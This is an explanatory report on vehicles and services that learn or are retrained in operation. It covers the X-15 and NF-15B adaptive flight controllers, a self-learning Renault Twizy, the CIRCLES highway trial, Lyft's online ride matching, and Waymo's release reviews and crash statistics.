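Few engineers have let a real vehicle learn in operation, even under supervision. NASA did so with an aircraft in 2006, and researchers did with a small electric car in 2018. The ride-hailing company Lyft has let software learn during commercial service, but the software chooses which driver to send and does not control the car. The largest trial in traffic, with about 100 cars near Nashville in 2022, used controllers that were trained beforehand and did not keep learning on the road.

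### The X-15 accident

Self-adjusting flight control dates from the rocket planes of the 1960s. The X-15, which NASA and the US Air Force flew at up to Mach 6.7, passed through very thin and very dense air in a single flight. The large control-surface movements needed to turn the aircraft in thin air can break it in dense air. The controller therefore has to change its gains, which set how far it moves the control surfaces for a given error. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a NASA paper, only the third X-15 had an adaptive flight control system.

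On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment reached the X-15's guidance and control systems. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the plane was then diving upside down at Mach 4.7. *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (The Aviationist, 2017) reports that as the air thickened, the adaptive system made the plane oscillate until it broke up, killing Adams. A less authoritative account, White Eagle Aerospace's *Dark November Day*, adds that the controller did not change its gains as the air pressure rose and effectively overrode the pilot.

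Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the plane's behaviour with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. This supports the view that the controller was one cause, but not the only one. The electrical fault came first, and the investigation board also saw problems with the pilot's orientation. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* reports that the board recommended a heading display in the control room and medical screening for vertigo.

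NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* notes that the adaptive controller had worked well on earlier flights. Those flights were evidence only about the conditions they encountered, which did not include recovering from a hypersonic spin. NASA still used concepts from the X-15's controller in the design of its Space Launch System rocket.

### A neural network in an F-15

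NASA's flights of 2006 tested whether a neural network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a modified F-15 whose main controller stayed fixed. Three small networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to its commands. Together they had only 23 adjustable weights. Every 0.0125 seconds, the software changed the weights by

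ΔW = −G(U·B + L·U·W)·dt,

where U measures the error in the aircraft's response, B is the network's input, G sets the speed of learning, and dt is the time step. The term containing L damps the growth of the weights.

The engineers also set a maximum size for each weight. "Dead zones" made the networks ignore small errors so they would not keep adapting to noise. To set the dead zones, the engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and added 20% to the resulting errors. The networks ran on a separate research computer, while the flight-critical computer enforced limits and ran safety monitors. In slides summarising the programme, Bosworth reports that only very aggressive pilot inputs led to safety disengagements, and that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning.

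To imitate damage, the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. Pulling the stick back then produced half the usual pitching force, and the plane rolled faster than it pitched. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. With no failure, both gave a 2 for holding position precisely. The table shows their ratings for the same task with the stabilator frozen.

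| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot | Networks off | Networks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation did not help consistently. In the best case, Pilot A's flight at 2° from trim, it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%, and the pilot said the plane felt more like the undamaged one. But two of Pilot B's three flights had a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections keep the plane rocking instead of steadying it.

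Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation by putting the recorded weights into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. One weight in the pitch network had grown large enough to distort the plane's roll response. Moving a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 returned the modelled roll response to normal. In flight, that weight had hardly moved, because the errors during the oscillation stayed within the dead zone, a range of small errors that the network ignores to prevent harmful learning. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but could also have made it too sensitive. Another safeguard, the limits on the weights, may have kept the pitch response from improving further, because a different weight did reach its limit.

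The ratings are hard to compare because the pilots were learning too. Pilot A's rating for the same failure improved from 5 to 3 on a later day with the networks off. The pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, and this may have affected what the networks learned. With two pilots and so few flights, nobody can separate the effects of the pilots' learning from those of the networks' learning. NASA later redesigned the system to reduce the oscillations, and it performed better in further flight tests.

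### A car that learned on a private road

The F-15's networks could only adjust a working controller, whereas Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, started with a randomly initialised driving network. They put it in a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The network received a camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and set the steering and a target speed.

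The network earned a reward for moving forward until the safety driver took over, so its total reward was roughly the distance it covered. The software updated the network's parameters after each attempt, while the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane. The parameters therefore never changed during an attempt, but each attempt used a new, untested version.

All of the network's parameters could change, so the safeguards had to be outside the network. An attempt ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, and the safety driver could take control with the steering wheel, the pedals or an emergency stop. The driver could also use an "undo" command to discard an attempt and restore the earlier network. This was needed when, for example, someone else wanted to use the road, because the network would otherwise have learned from an interruption unrelated to its driving.

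A car set to drive straight ahead needed an intervention every 22.7 m. After 35 attempts, a network trained on the raw images needed one intervention on the whole road. A version that first compressed the images completed the road without help after 11 attempts, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 m in total.

These are the best runs of each version, on the road where it had trained. Even without that selection, one 250 m run without an intervention would be weak evidence. Under the formula Kalra and Paddock used for deaths, it shows with 95% confidence only that the car needs an intervention less often than once every 83 m. The experiment does show that a full-size car can learn a simple task very quickly when recovering from a mistake takes ten seconds of repositioning.

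Kendall and colleagues foresaw two problems with their reward. As a car improves, interventions become rarer, so the car has less to learn from. It might also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres instead of mastering them. In later work, such as Lemmel and colleagues' small car, learning on the vehicle has still taken place only in closed settings.

### A hundred cars with frozen controllers

The CIRCLES project stopped its controller's learning before testing it in real traffic. The project aimed to smooth out stop-and-go waves, the jams that form without an obstacle when drivers brake and accelerate too sharply. If a few cars keep a steadier speed, the drivers behind them may waste less fuel. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial as the largest of its kind up to 2023.

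The researchers trained controllers with reinforcement learning in a simulator that replayed recorded driving from the same highway, Interstate 24. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one training set-up where a controlled car followed a recorded one and 24 simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. The researchers used only four recordings, chosen because they contained traffic waves.

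*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project moved from simulation to the road. Before the trial, the team stopped making substantial changes to the controllers. They then used simulations to compare 12 controllers for the cars, combined with two versions of a central planner that sent the cars target speeds. The simulations covered stop-and-go waves, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic, where the controllers were supposed to do no harm.

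On 97 of the 100 cars, the chosen network could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control. The software limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the previous second, and always to between 20 and 73 mph. The manufacturer's cruise control still kept the distance to the car in front. A bad decision by the network would therefore usually have made the car annoyingly slow rather than caused a collision with another vehicle.

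The team hired more than 150 drivers, who could take over at any time. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), they drove during the morning rush hour on five days in November 2022, while 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle on four miles of the highway. The team originally planned to send all the cars round one loop, but split them between two routes because it expected the single loop to cause a queue on an exit ramp.

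Lee and colleagues analysed two of the days. The controllers were active 38% of the time on the first day and 78% on the second, when the drivers were more comfortable with them and the cars received traffic information more reliably. The waves did not disappear, as the team had expected with so few controlled cars. The evidence for a smaller benefit comes only from individual episodes. In one, two cars with active controllers weakened a wave. It grew again as four cars with inactive controllers passed through it, then shrank when more cars with active controllers arrived. On the first day, an area of high fuel use coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were all off.

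Such episodes are hard to interpret because nobody randomized whether the controllers were on. Drivers may have switched them off because traffic was already bad, and the two days may have differed in other ways. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of a Berkeley post, reports a much larger effect, with energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. Lee and colleagues' two-day analysis does not establish a saving of that size.

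The trial gives better evidence about how to stage a deployment than about fuel use. It shows that a team can train a controller in simulation, restrict it to a few settings and run it in dense traffic with drivers ready to take over. Others have since used learned controllers to set variable speed limits on a road, as *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes.

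### Matching that learns during commercial service

Lyft's matching software is the clearest case of full online learning in daily commercial use. Every few seconds, it pairs the waiting riders with the available drivers. Sending each rider the nearest driver is often a poor choice. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes from the first rider and 10 from the second, while driver B is 2 minutes from the first and 5 from the second. Sending the nearest driver, B, to the first rider leaves A for the second, for a total pickup time of 12 minutes, compared with 8 if the drivers are swapped.

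A match also affects where drivers will be later. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how Lyft's software estimates V, the amount a free driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. After each match, it makes the update

V(here) ← V(here) + α(r + γ^d V(destination) − V(here)),

where r is the fare, d the length of the trip, γ a discount for later earnings, and α the speed of learning. The expression in brackets is the same kind of error that Lemmel and colleagues used to train their small car. Suppose V is $40 at an airport, and a driver there gets a $25 trip to a district where V is $30. Without the discount, the error is 25 + 30 − 40 = $15, so the software raises the airport's value by a small fraction of $15. When a driver waits without a trip, the value falls slightly. In Miami, the values rose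 above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when there were too few drivers, and came back down a few days later.

Only these estimates change during operation, while the rules for pairing people stay fixed. Each estimate is a weighted sum of simple factors such as district, time and vehicle type. The developers considered a deep neural network but decided it would not be transparent enough for such a critical system. Other companies have been more cautious about live learning. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a similar value estimate that engineers update by periodic retraining.

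### Switchback tests

Lyft could not measure the effect accurately by giving half of its riders the new software, because both halves would share the same drivers. If the new software moved drivers to better places, riders on the old software would benefit too, and the test would underestimate the improvement. If the new software assigned the best-placed drivers to the riders using it, the test would exaggerate the improvement.

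A switchback test avoids this by running the new software across a whole city for some periods and the old software for others. For each pair of neighbouring periods, Lyft randomly chose which version ran first, then reversed the order the following week. If the new software ran on Monday from midnight to 1 a.m. in the first week, the old software ran at that time in the second. This kept ordinary differences between rush hour and night, or between weekdays and weekends, from distorting the result.

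The method works only if the effects of one period fade before the next. Drivers the new software has moved across a city do not return immediately when it is switched off. Lyft found that most measures took two to three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours, and the analysts discarded the data around each switch. A week has 168 one-hour periods but at most 42 four-hour ones. With a quarter as many periods, the uncertainty roughly doubles if the periods are independent and equally variable, so the test had to run longer.

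After about a month of testing across its regions in 2021, Lyft reported 13% fewer requests for which it could find no driver, 3% fewer cancellations by riders and 1% more five-star ratings. It used internal models to estimate the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked for Lyft, give no confidence intervals. The design makes a real improvement plausible, but outsiders cannot judge how precise the 13% is. Periods of a few hours are also too short to show slower effects, such as drivers changing their working hours because their earnings have changed.

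Gains measured elsewhere are similar or smaller. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports that a learned dispatch system at the Chinese company DiDi raised drivers' total income by just over 1.3% in A/B tests. A statistical analysis after full deployment found improvements of up to 5.3% in major measures, but such an analysis cannot compare the old and new systems as directly as a randomised test.

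An early version of Lyft's matching software ignored some complications of the real market and recommended poor matches in many cases. In practice, riders cancel, drivers get a new passenger before dropping off the last one, and one car may qualify for several types of ride. The software also learns from changes made by other teams at Lyft, such as changes to prices or driver bonuses, so those teams had to coordinate. Sébastien Martin, one of the developers, told Kellogg Insight (2023) that carrying out such a project within the company mattered more than the mathematics.

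### Why the cost of an error matters

Azagirre and colleagues acknowledge that online reinforcement learning is mostly confined to games, simulations and relatively low-risk uses. One reason is that ordinary errors are easy to count. If 5% of ride requests found no driver, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a 13% reduction in that rate would need about 17,000 requests under each version, assuming the requests were independent. A real test would need more because a driver shortage affects many riders at once, but Lyft handles hundreds of millions of rides a year. Road deaths are far too rare for a comparable test, especially of software that keeps changing.

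Bad matches are also easier to undo than driving errors. If the values go wrong, the company can return to the old software, and most of the harm ends within hours. Restoring a car's old software does not help anyone the car has already hit. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors to learn their consequences. Lyft can afford to send a driver on a few unprofitable trips, but driving software should not learn which gaps in traffic are too small by trying them.

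Mistakes that usually have minor consequences can still do harm. A rider whom the software leaves waiting at night may be in danger, and waits could grow longer in some districts even if the average improves. The same argument can also support learning in a safety-critical system if the alternative is worse. A pilot with a jammed control surface may reasonably accept a network that sometimes causes oscillations if the fixed controller is likely to lose the aircraft. In an undamaged aircraft, the same network provides little benefit and can still do harm, which is why NASA gave it dead zones.

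Traffic signal control falls between ride matching and driving in how much harm an error can do. If fixed logic prevents conflicting green lights and enforces minimum timings, errors by a learned controller that only divides up the green time will mostly cause delay. But long waits can tempt drivers and pedestrians to cross on red, so some risk of a crash remains.

Most recent results for learned traffic signal control come from simulation. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than with fixed timings at one simulated junction, and 34.4% less than with actuated signals, which respond to detected vehicles. The results varied little over five random seeds, which shows that the training is repeatable in the simulator, but not how closely the simulator resembles a street.

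In a case study of another junction, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) found a smaller advantage over a stronger competitor, optimised actuated signals, with 11–31% less delay depending on the direction of traffic. A controller trained on one pattern of traffic did worse when the pattern changed substantially, and the researchers left the effects of faulty sensors to future work. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) also names unexpected demand as a key obstacle to practical use, along with the need to avoid training a controller from scratch for every new road network. A city could compare a learned controller with its existing signals in a switchback test, but neighbouring junctions would have to switch together, because a queue at one can block the next.

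## How operators say they retrain, check and release their systems

Robotaxi companies repeatedly retrain their driving software while carrying passengers, and most of what outsiders know about how they check each new version comes from the companies. Waymo has published the most detail, but it has an interest in presenting its process well because it sells rides and wants regulators to adopt the safety-case approach it already uses. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) described one of Waymo's technical posts as an attempt to build trust after fatal incidents involving pets. Waymo published a later post on the same day that Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reported the company's warnings about rivals that rely on a single end-to-end model. Outsiders have checked only parts of the process Waymo describes.

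### From fleet data to a new release

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a post from December 2025, describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the driving model practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. The outer loop starts from real driverless trips:

1. A model called the Critic searches the trip records for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better alternative for each case.
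3. The driving model trains on these alternatives.
4. The new version drives in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the fixes worked.
5. Waymo releases the version only if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that feedback from riders and local communities also helps engineers find cases worth fixing.

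Steps 2 and 3 resemble R2LPL, Gong and colleagues' method of learning from simulated mistakes. Unlike Gong and colleagues, Waymo gives no before-and-after scores, and it doesn't explain in its posts how it keeps a retrained model from forgetting what it used to do well. A fix that works on the recorded cases may still fail on similar ones. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive said that a software release had addressed the cars' behaviour around school buses but had not fully fixed it, because each situation with a bus is different.

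Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too slow to run in a vehicle. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, and these run in the car. A student may fail to learn something its teacher can do, so this step could introduce a regression even if the teacher has improved, and tests of the teacher alone would not detect it.

Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving model would risk "grading its own homework". But the Critic, the simulator and the driving model all come from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, though it could also give all three the same blind spots. If the underlying model rarely recognises a person lying in the road, the car may fail to stop, the simulator may seldom create that situation, and the Critic may not flag the failure. Rider complaints don't depend on the model, but they arrive only after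 the car has made the mistake.

While a Waymo car drives, a separate validation layer checks each path that the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. If this layer stays the same when the driving model changes, it can stop some regressions from causing harm. Salako and colleagues thought confidence in an update was easiest to justify for a system with a separate safety monitor, which an unchanged layer would resemble. However, Waymo describes the layer as AI-based and doesn't say whether the layer and the driving model change in the same release.

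### The tests Waymo described in 2020

Waymo divided its 2020 safety methods into three layers: hardware, driving behaviour and fleet operations. Hardware is the easiest to check, because engineers can specify what a part must do and measure whether it does. For instance, a car approved for highway speeds needs longer-range sensors than a car limited to 25 mph streets.

That approach is not enough for driving behaviour, which involves too many possible situations. Waymo's engineers first look for ways the system could cause an accident, including cases where every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. They then test the software in chosen scenarios, some taken from road logs and others built in simulation.

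In one set of tests, another road user creates an emergency and the car has to brake or swerve. Waymo compares the result with a simulated human driver's. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that each candidate release goes through every scenario chosen for its operating domain, and that the software counts collisions and serious injuries. The accompanying report lists which scenarios come from earlier releases and which are new. Rerunning old scenarios lets engineers check for regressions.

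Chosen scenarios can leave out something important, so Waymo also runs what it calls simulated deployments to estimate how often a version would crash, break traffic rules or fail to finish a trip if it drove without a human in a particular area. The first variant replays historical logs with the new software. This resembles shadow mode, except that the software runs on Waymo's computers instead of in a car. It covers a lot of driving quickly, and individual developers can run it themselves. The second variant puts the new version on the road with a safety driver and simulates only what follows each takeover. It covers less driving, but the new version controls the car most of the time.

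Waymo relied mostly on these predictions in 2020, when only 74,000 of its 20 million autonomous miles were driverless. At Kalra and Paddock's rate for reported crashes, human drivers would have had about 0.14 crashes over that distance, so even a driverless record with no crashes would have provided very little evidence about safety.

The operations layer deals with problems that appear after release. Employees, riders and the public can report safety concerns, and engineers on call day and night can take all or part of the fleet off the road.

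### The safety case of 2023

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out how Waymo argues that its tests are enough, which test results alone don't explain. The paper sorts hazards by origin. A sensor's blind spot is architectural, driving too close to a cyclist is behavioural, and a stranger getting into the car is operational.

For behavioural hazards, they ask five questions about each test:

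- How severe could the harm be?
- Did the car start the conflict or respond to someone else's mistake?
- Does the test concern obeying the law, avoiding conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun?
- Was the system working normally or with a fault?
- Does the result describe single events or an average?

The answers show what a test leaves out. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover a normally working car that responds to someone else's mistake. A perfect score would not show how often the car causes conflicts itself or how it drives with a broken sensor, so Waymo needs other tests for those. The last question matters because a fleet with a low average crash rate can still do something unacceptable in a particular situation.

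Favarò and colleagues also distinguish evidence from before and after a release. Before a release, the company can only predict how the new version will perform. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with how the cars actually perform, and its confidence can grow as they drive more miles. Favarò and colleagues expect it to take years to reach high confidence from actual crash records. If the software changes more often than that, the safety argument depends on how accurate the predictions are.

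A known weakness of safety cases is that their writers tend to collect favourable evidence. Waymo says that the people who write its safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and that another reviewer checks for bias. But this reviewer is also internal, and Waymo has not published the safety case. Favarò and colleagues call their paper "a methods paper, not a results paper".

Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, audited how Waymo builds and manages its safety case. Waymo says the auditors reviewed its safety-case policies, interviewed staff to see whether they followed them, and found that the programme met an industry guideline and an international standard. It doesn't say that the auditors repeated any tests or judged whether a particular release was safe.

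### The twelve criteria of 2025

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before a deployment. The criteria concern residual risk, the risk that remains after the company has taken its safety measures. The authors work for Waymo, which still pointed readers to the paper in a September 2026 safety update.

| Criterion | Main evidence |
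|---|---|
| System safety | Analyses of possible faults, design gaps and misuse, and checks that engineers have dealt with them |
| Cybersecurity | Estimates of how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each written requirement, and the risk from any that lack a pass |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated emergencies that other road users start, compared with a reference model of driver behaviour |
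| Predicted collision risk | Real and simulated collisions and near misses, compared with human rates and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving, including near fast roads |
| Rules of the road compliance | Scenario scores, rates of compliance on real or simulated roads, and a closer look at sample events |
| Vulnerable road users interactions | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, from all the other criteria |
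| High severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff resolve serious ones on time |
| Field safety | Problems in cars already in service, and the state of the monitoring programme itself |

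Some release criteria measure how the car drives, while others check whether people have finished work such as the hazard analysis. An unfinished hazard analysis is a good reason to delay a release, but finishing it doesn't show that the car drives well.

The twelve criteria mostly compare a candidate release with human drivers or with a target. Only one, predicted collision risk, explicitly includes a comparison with earlier releases. Waymo also produces a separate "informative" report that tracks whether frequently measured indicators improve from one release to the next.

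Collision avoidance testing could let regressions through because Waymo grades scenarios in groups. Suppose the deployed version matches the reference model in every scenario of a group, and an update does better than the model in six and worse in five. The group's score can rise despite the five regressions. The review of high-severity scenarios or of software bugs might catch them, but no criterion, as worded, requires a count of cases that the deployed version handled and the update does not. That count revealed many of the losses in *ContinualDrive*.

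Waymo also uses driving records from earlier versions if they "remain behaviorally relevant". Salako and colleagues tried to solve the problem of applying old records to a new version by using an explicit probability that the new version is no worse. Favarò and colleagues say that reliance on older data may depend on how much the system has changed, but they give no formula.

### Who approves a release

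Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, a group of executives, makes the decision. It also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a favoured release misses it.

The Board doesn't combine the twelve results into one number, and no criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator seldom shows that the risk is unreasonable, although single events have blocked one deployment and restricted another. Without a fixed formula, the Board can use its judgement about unusual evidence. But the people who judge each release work for a company that benefits from it, and an outsider with all twelve reports could not work out what the Board should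 have decided.

The Board attaches conditions to its approval. It can exclude weather such as dense fog, limit the fleet's total mileage, and allow more driving in some cities than in others. It also sets how quickly the release goes out to the fleet, and staff monitor whether the cars perform as predicted during the rollout.

A gradual rollout is more likely to reveal frequent failures than rare ones. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and sends a new release to 5% of its cars for a week before the rest. Those cars drive 200,000 miles. If the release causes a failure every 20,000 miles, engineers should see about ten. If it causes one every million miles, they have only an 18% chance of seeing any before the rest of the fleet gets the release. Limiting the miles driven with the new release reduces how many of these rarer failures can happen before the next review.

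### Routine releases and larger changes

In 2020, Waymo said that any new version of its driving system needed a readiness decision. In *Safe to Deploy*, the post that introduced the twelve criteria, Waymo says it applies the same analysis to "safety-relevant software updates", new areas and new vehicle platforms. The newer wording doesn't make clear whether some updates receive a lighter review. If they do, someone has to decide which updates are relevant to safety, and that is difficult to judge when a model has been retrained.

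A routine release keeps the same vehicles, roads and cities, so Waymo can reuse its scenarios and compare the new version with a driving record from the same conditions. Larger changes make some of that evidence less relevant.

When Waymo enters a new city, it compares the car's performance with a proven baseline and adjusts the AI to local differences where needed (Waymo, 2025). In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with California's utilities regulator, Waymo says it completes a validation process before driverless operation in any new area and then expands in steps. If cars in older cities receive the same release, engineers also need to check it there for forgetting.

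Waymo may add special reviews to its usual criteria when a new vehicle places sensors differently or responds differently to the brakes. Waymo (2022) reports that when it brought its fifth-generation system to San Francisco on the Jaguar I-PACE, it drove 2.7 million autonomous miles there in a year with specialists at the wheel. At the rates Kalra and Paddock give, human drivers would have about five reported crashes over that distance, but only 0.03 deaths. Such a trial can reveal common problems with a new platform, but it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes. In July 2026, the Hyundai IONIQ 5 was at the same stage, driving itself with a specialist on board (Waymo, 2026).

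Waymo's move onto freeways shows how long it can take to add a new type of road. In January 2024, Waymo (2024) was preparing to remove the specialist from its freeway cars and planned to let employees ride first. It opened freeway rides to paying customers in November 2025. By then, according to Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025), the company had spent more than a year testing with employees and their guests. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that the cars use the same software and sensors as on city streets, and that Waymo ran additional simulation and closed-course tests. Waymo didn't need a separate driving system, but it did need new evidence for freeways, where a stop that would only be inconvenient on a side street can be very dangerous at 65 mph.

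### Other fleets and customers' cars

Waymo can take this approach partly because it controls its cars. In 2020 it contrasted itself with companies that sell vehicles to the public, saying that direct control lets it detect problems immediately and correct them quickly. A company that updates customers' cars can choose who receives a release first, but it has a harder time limiting how many miles the new version drives because the owners decide when and how much to drive.

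Tesla has used safety monitors in the cars of its Austin ride service to limit the risk. When Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, Tesla's monitors still sat in the driver's seat on highway trips and in the passenger seat on others, according to Insurance Journal. Such trips can supply driving data before a company removes the monitor, but a monitor who can step in may also prevent some of the failures the company needs to learn about.

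Comma.ai's rollout of its steering-lag estimate to customers is a small, well-documented example of a phased release. In the first phase, openpilot ran the estimate in shadow mode, computing the lag without using it. This avoids much of the weakness of testing a whole planner in shadow mode, because the lag is a property of the car and openpilot can measure it regardless of which value the controller uses.

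Using the estimate changes how the car steers. At 30 m/s, an error of a tenth of a second in the lag would shift a steering correction by about 3 m along the road. The limits on the estimate also limit this error.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, began driverless testing on a closed course before moving to public roads. Its planned production trucks did not yet have all the required approvals, so Waabi added backup systems to a small development fleet to test how its software handles faults with nobody in the cab. The results may not fully apply to the production trucks, whose brakes, steering or backup systems may behave differently.

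Waabi also reports a "realism score" of 99.7% for its simulator in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score comes from comparing how the same system drives in paired real and simulated tests. Other companies don't share similar measurements, although Waymo says internal benchmarks show that its simulator is the most realistic yet. A high score on the scenes Waabi compared may not hold in rare emergencies, where real examples are scarce.

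This matters more as simulators begin to generate new scenes. In an example from Waymo (2026), a car is driving the wrong way. The simulation first follows a real event, then continues with model-generated camera and lidar images. Engineers can compare only the first part with a recording.

### What operators do not publish

Favarò and colleagues describe what Waymo measures in their 2025 paper but leave out all the targets, so readers can't tell from it what result would stop a release. In the high severity criterion, for example, the threshold for how common a scenario must be appears only as "X%". They argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they refer to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. Waymo said in 2020 that its specific collision-avoidance scenarios and metrics were proprietary.

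The 2025 paper doesn't give the dates or causes of the blocked and restricted deployments. It also doesn't report how many candidates fail the review, how many cases a typical release handles worse than the version it replaces, or how often Waymo stops or reverses a rollout. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell how strict the review is. If nearly every candidate passes, the engineers may be very good at fixing problems before the review, or the targets may be too easy to meet.

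Even simple counts of releases and reversals would help. If a company had released 40 versions and reversed none, and the releases were comparable and independent, an outsider could say with 95% confidence that its reversal rate is below about 7%. But a company with poor monitoring would also reverse few releases, because it would miss many of the problems. The number of test scenes that each release fails but the previous one passed would be more informative, particularly if the company also published the number that changed from fail to pass and reused some of the same scenes for each release.

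## Crash records of fleets whose software keeps changing

Waymo keeps its release results private, but it has to report its crashes to the US government. Those reports, together with mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, show that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They don't show how any single software update affected the crash rate.

### The US crash-reporting order

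Most of the evidence comes from crash reports required by the Standing General Order, which the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, issued in 2021. Companies must report a crash if an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly for tracking defects and enforcing recalls. They are also the only national record of crashes involving self-driving vehicles, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers.

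The order's largest gap is that it requires companies to report their crashes but not how many miles they drove, or whether a human was at the wheel for those miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash.

The crash-reporting rules have also changed. Until 2025, scraping a car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a reportable crash. An amendment that Waymo (2025) dates to 16 June of that year brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, so reports could fall after that date even if the cars drove no better.

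Even the older reports need a lot of cleaning. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings to 2,450 distinct crashes, mostly by removing repeat filings and incidents off public roads. Companies also fill in the form differently. For a driverless trip, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while the robotaxi company Cruise listed a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "None" for 2021–2024 would get 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

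Tow-away crashes, a common measure of severity, are misleading too, because operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these texts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Jang attributes the mismatch to how the companies frame the events.

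### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below were calculated from the differences and percentages on the page. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts that treats the human rate as exact.

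| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver runs into the robotaxi.

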